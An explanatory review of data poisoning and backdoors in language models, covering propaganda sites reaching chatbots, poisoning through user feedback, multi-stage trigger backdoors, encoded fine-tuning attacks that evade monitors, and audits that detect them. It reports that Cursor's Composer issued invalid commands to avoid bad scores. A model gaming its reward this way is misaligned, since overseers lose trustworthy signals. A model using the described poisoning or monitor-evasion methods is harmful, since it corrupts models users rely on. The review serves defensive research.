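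Security writer Bruce Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* contains the same confusion. He quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article about being a champion hot-dog eater. Leading chatbots repeated the claim in less than 24 hours. No developer trains and releases a new model that fast, so the chatbots must have found the article through search.

### The Pravda network

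The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites, run from Moscow, that spread pro-Russian claims. According to a France 24 report in the AI Incident Database, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that the network probably aimed to influence language models more than human readers, and called this "LLM grooming".

Producing this much material did not require a language model. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports, citing the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, that the network copies material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produces nothing original. An attacker with plenty of existing propaganda may need only software that republishes it.

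NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. NewsGuard asked specifically about claims that the network had spread, so the figure does not measure everyday use. It also cannot isolate the network's influence, because the sites copy their material and a chatbot could have got the same claim from the original publisher.

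Much of the evidence suggests that chatbots pick up the network's claims through search. NewsGuard itself, as quoted by Meduza (2025), described the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that chatbots cited the network's sites as sources, which suggests that they had looked the pages up. Lawfare adds that some failures occur without any plan to corrupt AI. On subjects that reliable outlets hardly cover, called data voids, a widely copied falsehood may make up most of what a search engine finds.

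None of this rules out an effect on training. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an article on whether Russia is really grooming AI or the alarm is a moral panic, and the published audits can't settle that question for trained models. Settling it would require turning off web search and comparing models trained before and after the network published a claim, preferably one that appeared nowhere else. Nobody seems to have reported such a test.

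The Pravda network is large enough that an effect is conceivable. If each of its 3.6 million articles had 300 tokens, they would make up about 0.1% of a training set of a trillion tokens. If filters kept the same share as in the test by Graf and colleagues, about 0.006% would remain. That is within the range of rates that shifted preferences in their small models, but ordinary fine-tuning then removed most of the shift. Removing duplicates should also eliminate a larger share of this material than of most text, because so much of it is copied. A language model could rewrite each article to make the copies look different, which might be more useful to a network like Pravda than writing new propaganda.

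## Continual learning: theory and experiments on models that keep training

Poisoned data on a web page may take months to reach a model, but if a developer keeps training the model after release, users' conversations and ratings can reach it much sooner. An attacker then gets many chances to add poisoned data and can see the effect of each attempt.

### Who trains on users' data, and how often

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new versions of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the announcement to March 2026. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs benchmarks and releases the new version if the scores haven't dropped.

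Composer has already learned unwanted behavior this way without any attacker. Cursor used to discard examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands to avoid a bad score on tasks it would probably fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. The engineers noticed the change through monitoring and corrected the reward.

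Other developers confirm that they train on users' data but don't publish a schedule. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026), ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that it would start training on individual users' sessions with Copilot, its coding assistant, on April 24 unless they opt out. GitHub explains on its blog that the data can include the code users accept and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Both companies exclude business customers by default.

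Anthropic keeps consumers' chats and coding sessions for up to five years if they allow their data to be used for training. According to heise's *Opt-out required*, the company justifies this by saying that models released today began development 18 to 24 months ago. At that pace, an attacker might wait a year or more to find out whether a false rating had any effect.

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users as an additional reward. OpenAI later wrote that this may have helped make the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The votes were presumably honest, so the episode shows that user feedback can shift a commercial model, but not that one malicious user can do so.

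### What one user's votes can do

Hillel and colleagues tested that second possibility on small open models. Their attacker, who can only prompt and vote, asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one and downvotes the true one. The random choice helps the attacker because training has little effect on an answer the model already gives every time. GPT-5 also complied with such requests, producing the false statement 43% of the time, but the researchers didn't train it.

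The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B on a simulated log of 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of feedback, and checked the results on Qwen2.5-7B. The training method, KTO, learns from single votes. The model was then tested without the attacker's instructions, on both two-choice and open-ended questions.

| Planted change | False or insecure option chosen, out of two | Open-ended answers |
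|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things, such as an animal called a "wag" | Rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% | Model returned to its original answers |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | Model returned to its original answers |
| Code that skips a security check | Rose to 53% | Insecure in 60% of solutions |

Random guessing between two options scores 50%, so a score of 51% means that the votes made the model unsure whether wags exist but did not convince it. The false news had a clearer effect, but only when the model was shown the false headline. In open-ended answers, neither kind of false fact took hold even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. With 5,000 of 10,000 poisoned, the false content appeared in 16% of answers.

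The insecure code is the most worrying result because it carried over to ordinary requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write the code both ways, so the votes only had to change which way it was more likely to use. An invented animal, by contrast, has to replace the model's existing answer.

The researchers also inserted 200 poisoned examples directly, pairing each question with the false answer. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of two-option tests and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. An attacker who can supply text, and could therefore use a generator model, has far more influence than one who can only vote. A generator would add little to the voting attack, because varying the wording of the attacker's requests improved open-ended results by only about 2.5% and made no significant difference to the two-option tests. A person could also cast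 200 votes in under three and a half hours, at a minute each.

### How far this is from a commercial service

The simulated log went straight into training, with no limit on votes per account and no search for suspicious patterns. It was also very small. The most diluted test that Hillel and colleagues highlight had 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They conclude that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share. But a large service may well collect millions of votes, and 200 poisoned votes among a million would be about fifty times more diluted than that test.

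The result also depends on how the developer uses the votes. The researchers report that with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the poison appeared in 11% of two-option tests and 5% of open-ended answers. They call this comparable to the result with KTO, but it is much weaker. Combining votes with several other signals, as OpenAI did in 2025, might weaken the attack further.

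Testing each update on benchmarks would probably not help much. Scores on a short version of MMLU hardly changed after the attack. The insecure code also does what the user asked for, so a benchmark that only checks whether a program works would pass it.

### Poison at more than one stage

Developers usually train a model on written examples before training it on preferences, and different people may supply the data for each stage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase is present. They tested the backdoor on Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3.

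The first stage used 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Replacing 90 of these refusals (2%) with harmful answers gave an attack success rate above 90%. Training on clean preferences then cut that rate to nearly zero. Sanderson and colleagues found that a little poison in the preference data could bring the backdoor back, even though a developer who tested the model after the clean training would think it was gone.

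With DPO as the second stage, poisoning only the preference pairs, at a rate of 1.5%, gave 92.8% success on the smallest Qwen model. Splitting the same total between the two stages gave 100%. The gain is modest, and the total is a poor measure of an attacker's effort because it adds percentages of two different datasets.

The combination mattered more with PPO, which first trains a reward model on people's preferences and then trains the language model to earn high scores from it. Poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect. Poisoning both largely worked on the bigger models but failed on the smallest, even with 5% of the preference pairs poisoned, a share that few outsiders could reach in a company's data.

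The experiments with strong results all used the same trigger at both stages, which implies either one attacker with access to both or attackers who had agreed on a phrase. When the triggers differed, the attacks did not reinforce each other. With DPO, the later trigger dominated, and with PPO, neither had much effect. Attackers who don't know about each other therefore gain little from each other's poisoning, although Sanderson and colleagues present the combined attack as a danger from several attackers whose efforts look harmless separately.

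Automation could help one attacker reach several sources of data, but poisoning the preference stage takes almost no writing. The attacker adds the same trigger phrase to existing prompts and swaps the labels on the two existing answers, so that the worse one counts as preferred. When a clean DPO stage came between poisoned examples and poisoned PPO, it mostly removed the backdoor, and the later poison did not restore it. Training that uses automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, needs no preference data from outsiders, so the attacker cannot poison it this way.

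### From one model to the next

Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote, which could pass poisoning from one model to the next. The evidence is indirect. In subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer, a teacher's preference reached its students through data that seemed unrelated to it. But Phantom Transfer's teachers got their preference from a hidden instruction rather than from earlier poisoning, and the experiments covered only one step from teacher to student, so they don't show whether a planted bias would fade or grow over several generations of models.

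A bias that appears in ordinary answers should pass to the next model more easily than a backdoor with a rare trigger. If nobody types the trigger while the old model is producing the new training data, the planted behaviour won't appear in that data, although a subliminal trace might. A tendency to write insecure code could plausibly spread through ordinary answers, since users may accept a coding assistant's suggestions without noticing the flaws, and that code can become training data for the next version.

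### A game between attacker and trainer

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study when a model can still learn the right answer although an attacker keeps interfering. The model receives T batches of data, one after another. After batch t, the trainer chooses the weights w that minimise

average loss on batch t + ½‖w − w₍t−1₎‖²,

where w₍t−1₎ are the previous weights. The second term penalises movement away from them. A matrix H₍t₎, which the trainer chooses, sets how heavily each direction of movement counts in it. With an extremely large H₍t₎, the model stays where it is and ignores the batch.

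The attacker adds a disturbance η₍t₎ to the batch, whose average squared size can't exceed a budget M. The trainer wants to minimise the excess risk R, which is the model's error beyond that of the best possible model, and the attacker wants to maximise it. This gives the minimax game

min over H₍t₎, max over η₍t₎, of R(w₍t₎).

An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned batches, K, grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if K stays below a fixed number however long training continues. It is bounded if the budget M grows more slowly than T, and unbounded if M grows at least as fast. A bounded attack can therefore get stronger over time. Hu and Duan also distinguish poison that pushes the data in a particular direction on average from poison that only adds noise.

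| Frequency | Budget | Kind of poison | Can the trainer guarantee that the error shrinks to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded or unbounded | Directional push | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Noise only | No |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, by checking successive updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Noise only | Yes, by protecting the most sensitive directions |

The negative results mean that no method of this type can be guaranteed to work in every case, though some of these attacks may still fail. The reason given for the first row is that a push in one direction across many batches can look exactly like a real change in the data. Sustained false voting belongs in this row because every vote favours the same statement. A sudden run of votes for a new claim might come from an attacker or from users who have read the news.

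The defence against infrequent attacks compares the last two changes to the weights, after removing the influence of everything that came before. If the result is unusually large, the trainer can't tell which of the two batches caused it, so it discards both updates and returns to the earlier weights. For linear regression, Hu and Duan prove that the remaining error is at most of the order of

K² / (δT),

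where δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm on clean data. The error therefore goes to zero as long as K² grows more slowly than T, and a fixed K easily satisfies this. If the natural noise in the data rarely takes extreme values, a stricter version of the check tolerates any K that grows more slowly than T.

The proof assumes that one unchanging linear rule links inputs to answers, that the attacker alters only the answers, and that the batches keep covering everything the model has to learn. Language models don't meet these conditions, since they are nonlinear and the right answer to a question about share prices changes daily. Hu and Duan argue that very large networks sometimes behave almost linearly during training, which makes the theory a useful guide but doesn't extend the guarantee to them.

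Excess risk is also a poor measure of success for language models because it is an average over all the data, so a backdoor that affects one answer in a million would hardly change it. Storage is another obstacle, since the full check stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p parameters, or roughly 1.5 × 10²⁰ for 7 billion parameters. Hu and Duan propose an approximation that needs only a small multiple of p.

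In tests on image classifiers with 10 of 100 batches poisoned, the defence detected every attack, both when only the last layer of an existing model was trained and when a small network was trained from scratch. An older method that mixes stored clean examples into each batch performed better against infrequent attacks than a standard method that only limits changes to the weights, but it did significantly worse under frequent attacks. The best choice of defence may therefore depend on how often attacks occur.

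### A limit on the damage

If an attacker never stops, the trainer may have to accept some error and try to limit it. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate limits on this error for an adaptive attacker who sees every past state of the model before choosing the next poisoned example. They assume that each new example is poisoned with a fixed probability ε and that the attacker must choose poisoned examples from a limited set.

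A running average shows why both assumptions matter. Suppose a model estimates an average by moving a small fraction of the way towards each new value. If 1% of the values are poisoned and each of those is 10 units above the true average, the estimate settles, on average, 0.1 units too high. Doubling either the share of poisoned values or their distance from the true average doubles the error, so an attacker who could submit arbitrarily distant values could make the error arbitrarily large.

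The general theorem works for any function λ that assigns a number to each possible state of the model. Let ℓ(θ) be the damage when the model has weights θ, and let θ′ be its weights after the next update. The attacker's long-run average damage is then at most the largest value of

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

over all possible weights and all permitted poison, where E is the expected value. Over many updates, the changes in λ largely cancel out, which leaves the average damage. Every λ gives a valid limit, so the task is to find one that gives a low limit and is easy to compute.

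Bose and colleagues did this for averages, linear classifiers and a simple reward model, which predicts how helpful people will find an answer from features extracted by BERT, an older language model. The reward model was much more vulnerable under some choices of learning rate and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) than under others, so a trainer could use the calculated limits to pick safer settings.

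This comes closer to how developers use ratings, but only the final linear layer of the reward model was trained. The guarantee doesn't cover a reward model that trains all its weights, or the language model that learns from its scores. The assumption that the probability ε is fixed is also doubtful for an online service, because an attacker can raise ε by using a program to open more accounts. The result is compatible with Hu and Duan's negative result. A constant stream of directional poison can prevent the error from reaching zero, but the error may still stay small if the poison is rare and not too extreme.

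### From an occasional attack to a constant one

Suppose a developer updates its model every five hours and an attacker needs 200 false votes to poison one update. The figure of 200 comes from the experiment by Hillel and colleagues and could be far too low for a real service. If a person voting by hand poisons five updates and then gives up, the number of poisoned updates is K = 5. If a program keeps poisoning every tenth update, K = T/10, where T is the total number of updates. The table shows K²/T, the part of Hu and Duan's bound that depends on the number of attacks.

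| Updates (T) | Time | Person, K = 5 | Program, K = T/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 weeks | 0.25 | 1 |
| 400 | 12 weeks | 0.06 | 4 |
| 1,600 | 11 months | 0.02 | 16 |

The effect of the person's attack shrinks as clean updates accumulate. For the program, the bound keeps growing until it guarantees nothing, but the attack could still fail. The program casts no more votes per poisoned update than the person did, and it falls into the frequent category only because it keeps going. A simple script could cast the votes. A language model would be more useful for making the accounts' other conversations look ordinary.

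Rate limits make this harder. If the developer counts at most two votes per account in each update, the attacker needs 100 accounts. Account checks, such as requiring a payment card or several weeks of normal use, make each account harder to get. Generated text could help fake the normal use, but it doesn't lower the cost of payment cards.

Holding votes for 30 days before they enter training gives the developer time to find linked accounts and delete everything they submitted. The attacker also has to wait a month, instead of five hours, to learn whether an attempt worked. Updating less often is not enough by itself, because an attacker can still poison the same share of updates, such as one monthly update in ten.

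Delay is a drawback for a company like Cursor, though. Jackson and colleagues want to train each version of Composer on sessions with that same version, because learning from an older version's sessions is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. With an update every five hours, a 30-day delay would leave the sessions up to 144 versions out of date.

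## Detection trials: screening datasets and auditing trained models

A developer or fine-tuning service can look for poison in four ways. Before training, it can judge each example alone, or it can search the whole dataset for patterns that no single example shows. After training, it can audit the model. Once people are using the model, it can monitor requests and the model's answers. Checks before training can save the cost of a training run, but only the later checks can show what the model has learned.

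A defence that combines several stages can still fail. The fine-tuning survey by Li and colleagues describes an attack on GPT-4, through OpenAI's service, that hid harmful text by encoding it. The attack defeated a four-layer defence: screening of the data, extra safety examples in the training set, an evaluation of the finished model and a filter on its answers.

### The limit of pointwise detection

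In some experiments, screens that judge one example at a time caught only 5% to 8% of AutoBackdoor's questions and at most 5.8% of Phantom Transfer's data. A better screening model might catch more, but Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that some attacks would get past any screen that sees only one example or conversation at a time.

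The first of their two premises is that providers allow some requests that contain harmful text, as long as the request itself is harmless. For example, a website's moderator may need a model to classify a threatening message. In its published rules in 2024, OpenAI told its models to translate, summarise or classify text that a user supplies, provided they add no significant new information.

The second premise is that a model's harmless answers vary. A model can word the same answer in several ways, or choose among several correct answers, and the same variations recur across many questions.

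If both premises hold, a customer can train a model so that its choice among harmless variations carries information. The provider allows each request, and the original model might well have given each answer. The harmful meaning lies in a pattern that connects requests and answers across the dataset. Nothing in a single exchange distinguishes it from honest use, so a pointwise monitor has to allow both or block both.

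A provider would find it hard to remove either condition. Refusing all input with harmful text in it would make the model useless for moderation. Banning such text only from training data would not be enough, because the attacks still worked without it, though usually less well. And some variation in wording is normal for any language model.

Davies and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which accepted the training data. They used multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's rules forbid the model to answer. They also built two monitors from another OpenAI model, one to look for rule violations and one for anything suspicious. On the more dangerous of two subjects, both attacks produced 98.4% correct answers without the monitors, and 96.7% and 82.0% with them. The monitors were more effective against two older attacks that use visible codes, reducing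 correct answers from 62.3% to 16.4% for one and from 90.2% to 34.4% for the other.

The experiments cover only multiple-choice questions, where an answer reveals only which of four options is right. Davies and colleagues outline an extension to longer answers but did not test it, and they don't consider their method the most practical attack. The argument also doesn't apply to defences that compare many examples. The title of the February 2025 preprint, *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, suggested a broader claim than the published title does.

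Draganov and colleagues later reconstructed both attacks with harmless questions. They mixed 1,035 encoded examples with 1,035 ordinary multiple-choice examples and gave GPT-5 a full description of the attack, including the code. GPT-5 removed every encoded example and kept every ordinary one. This shows that the examples are undetectable only to a monitor that lacks the description, but it doesn't refute the argument, since no ordinary defender would have the code. The researchers tested only the filtering, and it is unclear how many innocent requests that closely resemble the attack GPT-5 would have removed.

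### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

A provider can examine the whole dataset, the original model and the trained one, not just single examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave all three to an agent and asked it to judge how dangerous the fine-tuning job was.

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, with instructions but no special training. It could read training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset from another model, put the same question to the original and the trained model, and run code. It could also run HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either unchanged or adapted to a suspected attack, for example by adding a possible trigger to every request. It could investigate for any length of time before giving a risk score from 0 to 10.

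The adapted benchmark is useful because several of the malicious models looked fairly safe under ordinary questioning. If the auditor notices an odd phrase in the training data, it can test whether that phrase changes the trained model's behaviour but not the original model's.

Egler and colleagues reproduced eight attacks from earlier research on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Two train the model so that a particular system prompt works as a jailbreak. Two hide harmful text in a secret code, and one mixes 1% malicious data into ordinary examples. Another trains the model on insecure programming code, which causes emergent misalignment, and a variant makes the effect depend on a trigger. The last trains the model on lists of numbers from a misaligned teacher model, as in subliminal learning. All eight got past OpenAI's existing checks, and its moderation tool flagged nothing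 in most of the datasets.

The five benign jobs included some difficult cases. Two used general collections of instructions and answers, Alpaca and HelpSteer. The other three used questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

The researchers ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, and report more than 1,400 in total. The table shows how often audits of malicious models raised an alarm, at three false positive rates.

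| What the auditor could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Standard harm benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
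| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, and running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With every tool, the auditor had a detection rate of 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 23.1% when it only read the data and 19.4% when it only used the standard benchmark. When it only questioned the models, the rate was 1.4%, presumably because it had little idea what to ask without seeing the data.

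The auditor detected every attack at least some of the time, and often explained it correctly. In one case it worked out a code from three training examples, sent both models a harmful request in that code, and decoded the trained model's harmful reply. This kind of attack had got past the four-layer defence on GPT-4, but the auditor could detect it. Summaries of the whole dataset helped the auditor find the buried examples.

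Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect. When the auditor flagged the model trained this way, it had often mistaken the instruction to reply only with numbers for a jailbreak. The auditor gave some of its highest risk scores to the model with a trigger. The researchers suspect this was because Claude's training data had included descriptions of such "sleeper agents".

An audit that used only the data and questions took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average training job cost $120. Audits that used the additional tools took longer and cost more.

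### One false alarm in a hundred

Egler and colleagues ran only 100 audits of benign models with each set of tools, 20 for each of the five datasets, so a 1% false positive rate means a single false alarm. With all the tools, allowing no false alarms instead of one lowers the detection rate from 56.2% (90 of the 160 audits of malicious models) to 6.2% (10 of 160).

The second-to-last row of the table shows how unstable this makes the results. When the auditor couldn't run code, it detected only 4.2% at a 1% false positive rate, but at a 5% rate it did almost as well as with all the tools. Running code can help with the two encoded attacks, but it can hardly explain a gap of 52 percentage points across all eight. More likely, a few benign models happened to receive very high scores in those audits.

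If the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The actual uncertainty is larger because the 20 audits of the same model aren't independent. A sixth benign dataset, such as a collection of medical or legal records, might trigger a false alarm in every audit or in none.

Some of the false alarms were also partly justified. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or helpful. Training on Alpaca can have a similar side effect. A more capable auditor would find more of these faults and raise more alarms about honest customers. It might also jailbreak an ordinary model and then wrongly attribute the harmful answers to the training. A provider therefore has to decide whether it wants to catch malicious customers or unsafe models,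 because a test for one will sometimes misjudge the other.

Repeating the audit may reduce false alarms better than adding tools. Egler and colleagues had ten auditors examine each job separately, then had an eleventh read their reports, investigate further and give the final score. Using only the data and questions, this group detected 49.4% of the malicious jobs without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor. At about $1 per audit, the group would cost around a tenth as much as the average training job. But it was tested on the same five benign datasets, so the absence of false alarms is not strong evidence that it would avoid them on other customers' data.

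### Rare attackers and repeated attempts

Suppose customers submit 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 100 are malicious, and the published rates hold. The auditor would flag about 56 of the malicious jobs and 1% of the 99,900 benign ones, or 999. About 95% of all flags would be false, and a provider that automatically banned every flagged customer would ban roughly 18 honest customers for every attacker.

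The alarms would still be useful for deciding which jobs to examine more closely. About one in 19 flagged jobs is malicious, compared with one in 1,000 overall. A human team could review the 1,055 flagged jobs much more easily than all 100,000, but it would miss the 44 malicious jobs that raised no alarm.

An attacker can also try more than once. If an auditor has a 56.2% chance of detecting each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of it catching all five of an attacker's attempts is 0.562⁵, or about 6%. The attacker would evade detection at least once about 94% of the time.

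That figure is probably too high for a real service, because a provider can close an account after the first detection. An attacker with one account then succeeds only if the first attempt gets through, which has a 44% chance. More attempts require more accounts, and the provider may be able to link those accounts through a payment card or a reused dataset.

Second, the outcomes of repeated attempts are correlated, because the 56.2% is an average over attacks that differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. An attacker who keeps submitting data in a code that the auditor can read may fail every time, while one who uses subliminal number lists may succeed on the first try. If the auditor always detected 56.2% of attacks and never detected the rest, trying the same attack five times would give the same 44% chance of success as trying it once. The true figure for five attempts should lie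 between 44% and 94% for an attacker who keeps the account and repeats the same attack.

### Auditing without the training data

A company that obtains a fine-tuned model from someone else may have no access to the training data. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an audit for this situation. It needs only the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models, including the probabilities of likely next tokens.

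They looked for poison that activates on a type of task rather than a trigger phrase. For example, one of their models inserts "Guatemala" whenever someone asks for a short verse. The auditor knows neither the task nor the inserted word.

The audit has two steps. The first runs both models on 141 kinds of task and measures how far apart their predictions are. If p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token and m is the average of p and q, the distance is

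½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m),

where KL(p‖m) is the sum of p·log(p/m) over all tokens. The distance is zero if the models agree completely. Ordinary training also moves the predictions apart, so a large distance doesn't prove anything, and this step only selects the three tasks with the largest averages.

The second step collects 90 answers per task from each model. It raises an alarm if the same word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the trained model's answers and in none of the original's.

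Sun and colleagues trained 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit detected the poison and identified the right task for 56 of them. Only 53 of the attacks had worked well, with the planted content appearing in at least 60% of answers, and the audit was correct for 45 of those. It was correct for 61 of 108 Qwen models. Of 30 clean models, it wrongly flagged one, which often used "make sure" when summarising dialogues.

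The audit does better on successful attacks partly because its alarm threshold is the same 60% that defines success. The attack had largely failed in most of the models the audit missed, but an attack that makes a model insert propaganda into half its answers would also count as a failure and could still do harm.

The audit needs to compare each model with the original to avoid false alarms. With this comparison, and if the auditor already knows the right task, the second step detects 64 of the 108 Llama models and raises no false alarms in 430 tests of clean models. Without the comparison, it detects 107 but raises 96 false alarms. Even with the comparison, the audit misses most attacks that planted the word "Birds" in verse, because the original model already used that word.

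The audit also depends on its list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Skipping the first step and checking all 141 tasks doesn't solve this, because doing so flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. An older method that tries to reconstruct a model's trigger flagged none of the 18 poisoned models they tested it on, which makes sense because these models have no trigger phrase.

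### Looking inside the model

A provider can also inspect a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at the first five tokens. They translated this difference into related words and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see how its writing changed.

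The texts were unrelated to the training, but the difference often revealed what the training was about. For a model trained on number lists that gave it a preference for cats, the related words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Egler and colleagues' auditor had struggled with the same kind of attack. Minder and colleagues used an agent built on GPT-5 to test 33 models. With this information, the agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as when it could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

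However, these models were all trained on very narrow data. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting to a concept that all the examples share, and found that mixing in ordinary text mostly removed the traces. The method may therefore work best on datasets that are almost entirely poisoned, and less well when a few poisoned examples are scattered through a large dataset.

*CANARY* (2026) targets that harder case, in which 1% to 5% of the training examples are bad. It also compares internal states, and needs neither labelled examples nor generated answers. It relies on the idea that harmful training changes a model's internal states before it affects the model's output.

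Such a change is hard to tell apart from the effects of training on clean data. Sun and colleagues tried to find the poisoned task from their models' internal states instead of their predictions. The poisoned task was among the top three for 73 of 108 models when they used predictions, but for only 25 or 29 when they used internal states. When they compared the internal states with those of clean fine-tuned models, the poisoned task was in the top three every time. But in a small follow-up test, one of these signals also ranked the task first in models trained on clean examples of it, so it had detected training on the task rather than poisoning.

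Research on hidden behaviour more generally has also found that access to a model's internals does not guarantee a better audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) is a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained against confessing them. An investigating agent did best with tools that only use a model's inputs and outputs, and some tools that performed well on their own did not help the agent much. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations.

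Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, then got better results on the same models with a tool that does need access to the weights. They made nearly 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours and trained a single add-on that makes these models describe their own behaviour. An auditor can attach the add-on to any other model derived from Llama 3.3 70B. Given ten guesses per investigation, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of investigations with this tool, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that uses the model's internals.

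Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on on nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The add-on's own training had included no ciphers, and it had no access to the fine-tuning dataset, but its answers identified the willingness to comply in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, by Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, introduced a benchmark for defences against this kind of attack.

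The figure is close to the auditing agent's 56.2%, but the two aren't comparable, because Shenoy and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of five guesses was right and report no false positive rate for this test. They acknowledge that the add-on often describes behaviours from its own training that the model it is examining doesn't have. On two models trained to underperform deliberately, 33.0% of its answers reported such behaviour, but so did 15.8% of its answers about comparable models without it. If malicious jobs were as rare as one in 1,000, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber true ones.

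*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, recommends testing both behaviour and internals at every saved stage of training, along with auditing the data. It says tests of internals can often find backdoors that behavioural tests miss. The results above suggest that their success depends heavily on the method. Simple distances between internal states did worse than tests of outputs, while an add-on trained on hundreds of known cases did better. Building those cases might be worth the expense for a provider with few base models and many customers, because the provider can reuse the add-on on every job.

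### Records of where data came from

Provenance records, which document a dataset's origin and history, can reveal tampering without anyone having to judge the content. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme for customers who don't fully trust the company that trains their model. Before training, the customer computes a hash of the dataset, a short fingerprint that will no longer match if anyone later alters the data, such as by adding poison.

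Comparing hashes gives no false positives for this kind of tampering, because unaltered data always matches. No auditing agent can guarantee a false positive rate of zero. But a match only shows that the data hasn't changed since the customer computed the hash. Data that was already poisoned by then will also match, so the check doesn't protect a fine-tuning service from a customer who poisons their own data.

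Hashes could help more with web data. If the maintainer of a dataset recorded a hash for each page when compiling the list, a developer who later downloaded the pages could reject any that had changed, including those on expired domains that an attacker had bought. This check would also reject every page that its owner had legitimately corrected or updated, so the false positive rate would no longer be zero. It would still accept any page that was already poisoned when the maintainer recorded its hash.

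If a developer records who supplied each example and an audit traces a planted behaviour to one contractor's examples, the developer can remove all of that contractor's data and retrain the model. Without those records, the developer would have to find the remaining poison by its content, which is harder when the poisoned examples look harmless.

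## Contests between adapting attackers and defenders

In most of the detection trials, researchers tested detectors on fixed sets of poisoned data or models. In co-evolution, an adaptive attacker and a defender learn from each other over repeated rounds. Researchers have to measure the result after each round, and preferably also test each side against outside opponents, because two sides that train only against each other may learn little that works against anyone else.

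*CoDeL* (2026) shows why attackers and defenders both need to learn. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads while working, such as a web page or email. The researchers ran ten rounds with both sides learning, and also tried freezing one side at a time.

| Who learned | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
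| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The 0% result is the least informative, even though it looks the best. The frozen attacker had a fixed set of attacks, and the defender had learned to resist nearly all of them within three rounds, so the later rounds taught it little. The last row shows what can happen when a defence does not adapt.

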